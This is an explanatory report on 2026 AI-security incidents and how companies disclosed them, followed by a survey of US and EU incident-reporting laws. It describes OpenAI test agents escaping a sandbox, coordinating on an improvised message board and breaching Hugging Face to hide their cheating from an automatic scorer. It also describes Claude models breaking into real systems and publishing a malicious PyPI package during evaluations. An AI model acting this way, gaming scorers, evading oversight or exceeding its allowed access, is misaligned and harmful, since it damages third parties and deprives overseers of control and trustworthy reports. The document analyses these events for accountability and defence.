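| Extent | No evidence of activity beyond the supplier's environment | No weights or customer data taken, no breach of core networks |

Neither of these accounts records Anthropic identifying the incident as the one Bloomberg reported. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the report, doesn't either. The company seems to have left readers to make the connection.

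They are probably the same event. The dates fit, since 7 to 21 April is two weeks. The descriptions of the method can also be reconciled. A request sent with a key must also specify a model, so the contractors could have obtained the key through the flaw and then guessed how to request Mythos.

The California bulletin also suggests that the August incident was not a separate one. Anthropic had told the authorities by 28 April that it had no other access concerns. If the incidents were separate, either that assurance was wrong or a second tip about contractors and Mythos arrived in the last days of April. Both are possible. Suppliers might also have been working with Mythos before the announcement, in which case the two weeks could have started before 7 April. Anthropic could settle the question by saying whether the incidents were the same.

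If the April statement and the August account describe the same event, the later one corrects the impression left by the first. The April statement described a "report claiming" access through "one of" Anthropic's suppliers. By August, Anthropic had confirmed the access and referred to suppliers in the plural. It also disclosed that the contractors had used Mythos without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

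Anthropic's 90-minute response was creditable, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos for about 14 days before Anthropic found out, and it did not find out by itself. In the Ding case, Google also responded quickly after a long failure to notice.

Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, but Anthropic says the access ended within 90 minutes of the tip. The tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment, and Bloomberg may have published the article before the access was closed or before it knew that it had been. It is equally possible that someone else told Anthropic that day.

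Anthropic reviewed the records and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He worried more about distillation, since unrestricted answers from the strongest model would have been excellent training data for a rival. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only from roughly 10,000 recorded conversations. Its records would show whether the contractors came near that threshold, but the published accounts don't include the number of conversations.

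### The larger failure on the same platforms

The contractors' key was the smaller of two failures on the platforms where outside workers talk to Claude and rate its answers. The larger was that Anthropic ran those platforms without the biological-weapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with Claude. These workers had been vetted by the suppliers but not by Anthropic. At the one-in-a-thousand rate used above, 50,000 people would include about 50 prepared to break the rules.

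A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had Claude search the stored conversations and flag anything dangerous. Nearly all of the 1,197 flagged conversations came from Anthropic staff or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were off. In August the company admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Contractors had reached Mythos from those platforms two months after the report was published.

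No outsider forced Anthropic to publish this failure, and without the disclosure the public would probably never have heard of it. The description is specific enough that other developers can search their own settings for a switch that disables both a filter and its records. Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly to prompt such checks. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

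A periodic report is a slow way to warn people, though. This one covered events up to 15 July and came out 115 days after the Bloomberg article. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), like most of the press coverage, led with the company's higher estimate of risk and a powerful model it was keeping for internal use. The contractor incident is public, but it is deep inside a 186-page report, where a security manager at another company could easily miss it.

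### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic withheld parts of the report, which its own rules allow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions.

The report lists ten measures that protect model weights, including limits on how much data can leave the network, as RAND recommended in 2024, and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Six of the ten come with reservations that Anthropic blacked out, without indicating which six. This secrecy is reasonable, because knowing where the protection is incomplete would help a thief, and Anthropic may need months to fix it.

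Anthropic also withheld details of the weak points in its monitoring of its own AI systems, to keep them out of search engines and training data. Future Claude models will learn from text on the internet, and a model that had read how to avoid the monitoring might be able to do so.

Before publication, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and staff messages and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes and which Anthropic published, was mostly favourable. But it criticised the company for blacking out an incident that it ranked among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and argued that the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still left the incident out entirely.

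A company's own model is a weak auditor, as the review acknowledged, though the model had little reason to invent a complaint against its maker. Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, but readers cannot test that assumption. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can order an outside review of the report but had not done so by August.

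## Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, 2026: announced by the victim

Hugging Face detected its July 2026 breach itself, whereas Anthropic had learned of its exposures that spring from outsiders. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had broken in during a security test. OpenAI was much faster than it had been with the 2023 theft from its staff forum, which it kept from the public for more than a year, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

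### What Hugging Face could say on 16 July

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system, in which an AI model plans and carries out steps without a person directing each one, had moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it distributes. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to directly contact anyone affected.

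Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let a person's software log in to the site, and to review recent activity on their accounts. It called this a precaution. OpenAI later found that its agents had come across Hugging Face users' tokens exposed on the internet and used them.

Before publishing, Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the breach to law enforcement. It said it had improved its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the first warnings that weekend did not reach anyone that quickly.

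The company also admitted that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a downloadable one with no restrictions, and both guesses pointed to a criminal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. By 21 July, ThaiCERT, a national response team in Thailand, was passing on the news in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

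### How the two companies made the connection

The models had escaped from a sealed test environment at OpenAI by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI ran there. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
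|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the test, and they let it continue | Some OpenAI staff |
| 11 to 13 July | The models are inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | Neither company knows the cause |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals odd activity linked to the test | OpenAI's security staff |
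| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | The public |
| 28 July | Reuters names Modal as a second affected company | The public |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents of its own | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish long reports | The public |

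Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, wrote that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. In its August technical report, OpenAI dates the first contact to 17 July. Both dates could be right if Nolan's source counted only the contact that revealed OpenAI's role, since on 17 July OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

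On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation. Neither company could have been sure of the match alone.

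OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials even if Hugging Face had said nothing in public. But because of Hugging Face's public notice, OpenAI's staff already knew of a breach that the credentials might be connected to. The notice also made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent, since the police and the press were looking for an unknown attacker. OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence.

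OpenAI's first statement was true but flattering. The headline of OpenAI (2026) presented the episode as a partnership with Hugging Face, and the text said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its models during the intrusion. The alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, and concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network. Reuters had reported that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's notice. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agent Breached Second Company, Report Says*, OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in Reuters' reporting but would not say what they were. The August report confirmed Reuters' main point.

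That report also describes warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised to talk to one another. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a server and switched it off, but tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents began their next escape a day later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* rightly focused on these dates. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Some staff therefore had the crucial information weeks before the breach, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

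### What the models reached and took

Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The company concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was records of searches and five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

The figure of five datasets repeated in news reports covers only the customers' share of the loss. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents also reached an internal database, several groups of production machines, a small number of code repositories and a store of 136 keys. They gained permission to change some of what they reached. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach other credentials and keys, and the company found no unauthorised changes in any software it had shipped. OpenAI is more specific on some points, saying that the agents downloaded four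 private code repositories and that one agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. It does not say how many rows were copied or whether anyone else saw them.

Hugging Face corrected its account as it learned more. It first gave the wrong duration, then explained that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. On 30 July it also softened its description of the five datasets, from test solutions to files apparently connected to the test. The older wording had already spread, and Elastic, a security company, still described the datasets as containing solutions. Dubach defends the corrections because dated changes let readers see what a company knew and when. Forlini (2026) found in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that another change, about Modal, had appeared "quietly".

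The agents had based their attack in a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power. The program was open to anyone on the internet and ran any code a visitor sent. Modal insisted that the attack had not compromised its own platform, and Hugging Face amended its post to say so. By then, headlines had described Modal as a second company that OpenAI's models had breached. OpenAI had said on 28 July that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, but it named none of them and promised to tell the owners directly. The August report still identifies one owner's service only as "Organization 1".

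### How much detail was too much

Hugging Face left several names out at first. In July it wrote that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender's request from an attacker's. It later named the models in its timeline as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had instead done the analysis with a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It described the software through which the agents had escaped only in general terms. OpenAI named the product on 28 July, after telling its maker about the flaw.

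Otherwise the timeline was remarkably open, and Forlini's printout ran to 23 pages. Willison, who writes for programmers, praised it as a "crash-course" in modern attack methods, but it could also teach criminals. Hugging Face seems to have considered this danger, because in the code that Willison reproduced, placeholders replace the harmful part and an internet address. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company said it had published the details "because the technique matters more than the incident".

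The timeline's benefit to defenders is clearer than its benefit to attackers. Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on immediately. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observed that the moves were old, while the attacker's speed and independence were new. If so, skilled criminals learned little from the timeline. Beginners may have learned more, but Hugging Face had fixed its own weaknesses before describing them.

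Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. It had a commercial interest in this advice, since it runs the best-known site for downloading such models. The advice is still sound, because a company in the middle of a breach has no time to deal with a supplier's safeguards blocking its requests. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models.

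### Did OpenAI say too little?

Most of the criticism of OpenAI was that it had disclosed too little. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more information about the case and for greater visibility into how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address, including whether the models had colluded.

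OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished its review, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating. That was reasonable three days after the first statement, since Hugging Face had taken 11 days to follow its short notice with a long one and had only its own side to reconstruct. But when Hugging Face's timeline came out, OpenAI's own account was only seven bullet points long.

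CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August demanding more detail, and that Alabama's followed with a subpoena two days before the report appeared. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, whose creator was convicted. One weakness in the comparison is that the law requires intentional access. Robert Morris released his program deliberately, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face. It is harder to rebut Schneier's view that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

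On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages, and an outside team published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The team had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was the critic who made the 13 points. The team stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

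Hugging Face had concluded in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's own report still explained the attack that way. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automatic scorer from detecting it. Hugging Face could not have discovered this motive from its own records, because the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on their improvised board, and some 700 joined the attack.

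METR thanked OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts and called this an excellent precedent. It has since asked for more. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and remove parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour.

Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left the agents' instructions out of its report. The report also contained no code and none of the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August. The missing code matters little because Hugging Face had published plenty, but without the instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents disobeyed a clear limit or nobody had set one. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this.

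### Anthropic checks its own tests

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review after OpenAI disclosed the escape, and it commends OpenAI for publishing. This is much firmer evidence that the disclosure prompted the review than the timing of the two announcements is.

Judging by the dates, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its tests. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an attack by an unknown AI agent, and Anthropic did not start a review. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agent had come from a developer's own test. Anthropic started checking its tests on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. Hugging Face could warn others about the attack, but only OpenAI could tell other developers that their own tests might have caused similar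 attacks.

Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, through an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. The earliest dated from April. Problems this rare are hard to find by sampling. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

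In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical details, but did not say whether anyone had warned the owners of the other 14 systems.

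It notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had noticed nothing. It kept all three names out of its report and promised to publish only one transcript within a week, to protect the organisations.

Anthropic was keen to distinguish its case from OpenAI's. It described its review as proactive, argued that its failure was mainly operational, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped on realising that the target was real. The last point is accurate, though Anthropic itself warned against concluding much from three incidents. "Proactive" is generous, since the company had missed the earliest incidents for about three months and looked only after OpenAI's case prompted it to. But nobody had accused Anthropic of anything, and it could have told the three victims privately without going public. It also disclosed that its instructions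 had wrongly told the models they had no internet access and had set no limits on where to look. Readers can therefore judge the models' conduct better than they can in OpenAI's case.

The breach may also have helped an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed on 28 July, according to Nolan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. A letter with that many signatures probably took longer than a week to organise, so the breach more likely added signatures than prompted the letter.

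### The Medicare portal, June to September

A victim may not know about a breach until someone else reports it. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model that was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government learned of this from OpenAI only in September, and announced it on the 24th. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

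Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes how OpenAI's and Albanese's accounts differ. OpenAI said its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese called the incident a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Both said there was no evidence that it had accessed patients' personal records. The website was meant to let anyone download statistics without logging in, so some of the model's activity there was ordinary use.

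The 84 days are far longer than the single day OpenAI took to admit responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, but they run from the access to the notification, and OpenAI may not have known of the access for much of that time. Measured from incident to notification, Anthropic was slower. Its earliest incidents date from April, and it told the victims on 27 July, at least 88 days later. Anthropic's record looks better because it also gave the date on which it found the incidents, three days before it told anyone. The fair test of OpenAI's conduct is the time between its own discovery and its message to Canberra.

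The delay probably did patients no direct harm, but it left the government unable to fix a weakness that someone else could have used. In the same months, OpenAI was promising to notify the owners of affected services. The government was not quick either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, describes delays and worries in Canberra.

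### Fireworks AI and the customers of its customers

Criminals were behind the next well-documented breach of an AI company. Fireworks AI, based in San Mateo, California, runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. It discovered the breach on 6 October 2026 and published a first notice that month. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the fuller notice it published on 9 November.

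Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks had attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The thieves took account and billing information, along with *secrets*, the keys and passwords that let programs connect to one another. A second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached those machines through the cloud company the next day. They got into internal company data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related material. Fireworks said that the incidents affected a limited number of customers and that it had notified all of them.

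The second breach came 17 days after Fireworks discovered the first. The published details do not show whether the same group was responsible for both, or whether anything stolen in the first breach helped with the second. Fireworks described the attacks as part of a larger series that Google's security researchers had just written about. This was useful context and also made the company look less careless.

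Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was one of the customers. It used Fireworks to run some of the AI models in its product, and to sort data for a feature called Insights, which shows customers how they use AI. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks' machines. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers. Notion began another investigation, switched off Insights and published its own warning.

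| Start of the count | Days until Fireworks first told Notion | Days until it mentioned customer data |
|---|---|---|
| First breach discovered, 6 October | 27 | 31 |
| Intruders reach research machines, 24 October | 9 | 13 |

Greig does not say which breach exposed Notion's data, so either row could apply. Notion's users could not be warned until Fireworks had worked out what the thieves had reached and told Notion, and Notion had worked out whom to warn. Many of them had probably never heard of Fireworks, and they had no contract with it entitling them to a direct warning. Deleting the data on 2 November was a sensible precaution against further theft, but it did not affect copies the thieves already had.

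Delays of this length can be expensive when keys are stolen. Google's researchers had described a growing crime called LLMjacking, in which thieves use a company's access to AI models and leave it with the bill. They had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations had lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, losses would reach $1 million in ten days, and Notion waited at least nine days for its first warning. Notion has not reported any such charges, and Fireworks said it was revoking the compromised credentials.

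## What has to be reported now, and to whom

Since the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers report some incidents. None would clearly have required OpenAI to report that theft, and the California and New York laws require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Older rules on personal data and on listed companies also apply to AI developers.

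| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws (California's version) | Any business that holds residents' personal data | Someone obtains certain kinds of personal data | 30 days | The people affected, and sometimes the attorney general | Mostly |
| SEC rule | Companies with shares listed in the US | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Investors | Yes |
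| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Weight theft that causes death or injury, and three other kinds of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only a yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | Only a yearly summary |
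| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A serious incident; the Code includes weight theft | 2 to 15 days under the Code, 5 for weight theft | The EU's AI Office | No |

### Personal data

Every US state requires businesses to tell people when someone obtains certain personal data about them. In California, this data includes a name with a Social Security number or medical information, and an email address with its password. Since January 2026, businesses there have had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell the people affected. A business that has to tell more than 500 Californians must also send a sample notice to the state attorney general, who publishes it.

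The lists of data that trigger a notice are fairly narrow. The hackers who breached Mixpanel in 2025 got no passwords, so OpenAI's notice to its users probably went further than most states required. A business that holds data for someone else must tell the owner about a breach, and in California it must do so immediately. Fireworks AI was in roughly that position with Notion in 2026, if the stolen data included anything on the list.

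Model weights, source code and chip designs are not personal data, so a developer can lose all three without having to notify anyone under personal data breach laws.

### Listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a much broader rule, in force since December 2023. A listed company must disclose any cyber incident it judges to be *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must file a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of that judgement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the form must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

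The rule covers more than personal data. According to a summary on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' notes, it defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or the information on them. Weights, code and designs all count as information. Accidents count too, according to Forvis Mazars' *Urgent Reminders on Required SEC Cyber Disclosures for Registrants*. So a packaging mistake like the one that exposed Claude Code's source could be a reportable incident at a listed company.

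The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", and it cannot postpone the filing because it is still investigating. Another note on JD Supra cites the SEC's example of a company that loses its "crown jewels" and may know enough to decide before it has all the facts. The weights of an AI developer's best model are an obvious candidate for "crown jewels".

Only the US attorney general can delay the filing, for up to 120 days in all, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A delay could matter in a case like Linwei Ding's. The rule took effect for large companies 11 days before Google discovered Ding's uploads on 29 December 2023. If Google had decided that day that the theft was material, the form would have been due on 5 January, the day before FBI agents searched Ding's home. Ding already knew by then that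 Google suspected him, but a public filing could easily warn a thief who was unaware of being suspected. The public learned of the theft from the indictment in March, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, had presumably concluded that it did not have to file.

Companies can also disclose incidents that are not material. Debevoise (2025), a law firm that reviewed the first year of filings, advises them to use a different section of the form or a press release. Investors who see a filing in the section for material incidents then know that the company considers the matter serious.

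The rule's future is uncertain. Five financial trade associations asked the SEC on 10 April 2026 to repeal it or narrow it considerably, according to the securities law blog Free Writings & Perspectives. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the trade group for US investment firms, adds that any change should extend to the equivalent rules for foreign companies. Thomson Reuters reported that in July the SEC scheduled a wider reform of its disclosure rules for the autumn. The proposal it published on 13 November deals with executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing disclosure requirements remain in effect.

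### California: weight theft counts only if someone is hurt

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, defines as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
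- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through an unsupervised cyberattack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

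A thief could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt. Lawmakers chose this threshold deliberately. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The condition also affects the deadline. If a gang steals a model's weights in January and uses them in October to plan an attack that injures people, the theft becomes reportable only in October. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, but may never discover it, just as Meta could not see what people did with the leaked LLaMA.

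The 24-hour deadline doesn't close this gap, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. On a literal reading, a developer that knew a terrorist group had its weights would not have to tell the state until the group had injured someone, though most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

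OpenAI's models may have come closer to triggering the law when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was surely far below $1 billion, but the provision on deception might apply. The models were trying to hide their cheating from the scorer of a hacking test, and the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour. It is hard to say whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to decide.

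If OpenAI filed a report, the public has no right to see it, because reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Members of the public can report incidents too. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

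### New York: a shorter deadline for the same incidents

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not apply to a theft that a developer discovered and dealt with in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

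The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident and likewise counts weight theft only if it causes death or injury. The deadline is tighter, at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that experience may make it better at interpreting these reports than an emergency-management agency.

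An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill would have covered far more. It defined safety incidents to include the theft or accidental release of weights, and any unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 might well have qualified, since Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. It would not qualify under the final text, because nobody was hurt and the contractors never had the weights.

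Maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The final penalty clause covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although smaller ones also have to report. The department has broad rulemaking power and might use it to ask for more information, but it probably cannot remove a condition that the legislature wrote into the definition.

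### The European Union: a code that names weight theft

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers a year later.

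The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for this duty. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Code as voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as adequate. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights "or associated assets", or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. Under the Code, unlike the American laws, a breach must be reported even if no one was hurt. Developers must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is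 resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Under the glossary, however, the AI Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm. The harms are death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen weights might count as harm to property, but this is a stretch. Recital 115, one of the Act's explanatory passages, refers to incidents caused by a model's development or use, and stealing a model is neither developing nor using it. In draft guidance on a related duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) also treated actual or potential harm as central to an incident.

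A developer could therefore argue that it has no duty to report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone. The argument is weak for a company that signed the Code, since a five-day deadline for stolen weights would be pointless if their theft never had to be reported. It is stronger for Meta, which did not sign and has to comply only with the Act. No court has decided the question.

### Four earlier losses under today's rules

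The table applies these rules to four of the earlier episodes as if each had happened in December 2026. The New York column shows what would apply from 1 January 2027.

| Episode | State breach laws | SEC rule | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | No | Probably not | No | No | No, but arguable for a leading model |
| Mistral's Miqu | No | No | No | No | No, but arguable for a leading model |
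| OpenAI's staff forum | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Google's chip secrets | Probably not | Only if material | No | No | No |

**LLaMA.** The leaked model is too small for any of the AI laws. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, and Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

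This is about 1/180 of the American threshold and 1/18 of the European one. If Meta's best current model leaked in the same way, California and New York would still not require a report unless someone was hurt. Whether the EU would require one is arguable, because Meta did not sign the Code and the files would have leaked from a recipient's computer rather than Meta's own secure storage.

The SEC rule covers Meta because it is a listed company. The torrent did not come from Meta's systems, but strangers could briefly download the files directly from Meta's servers, which could count as a cyber incident. That incident would be hard to call material, because Meta planned to share the model widely and gave away a better one that summer. A leak of a model that Meta was keeping to itself might be material.

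**Miqu.** Miqu was very probably below the EU threshold. Mistral retrained it from Llama 2, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the same method. Mistral's own training would have had to add more than ten times as much to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely for a company a few months old. Mistral has no listed shares, so it does not have to report to the SEC. It has signed the Code, which would bind it for a current model above the threshold. It could argue that the customer's employee was authorised to have the files and so was not an "unauthorised actor", but this argument is weak because nobody had authorised the employee to publish them.

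**OpenAI's forum.** As far as anyone knows, the intruder took no weights and no personal data of the listed kinds, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded. The only wording that might require a report is "associated assets" in the EU Code, which might cover a confidential design document stored with a model but would be hard to apply to staff discussing their work on a forum. OpenAI could therefore make the same choice today and not tell the public, the police or any regulator about the theft.

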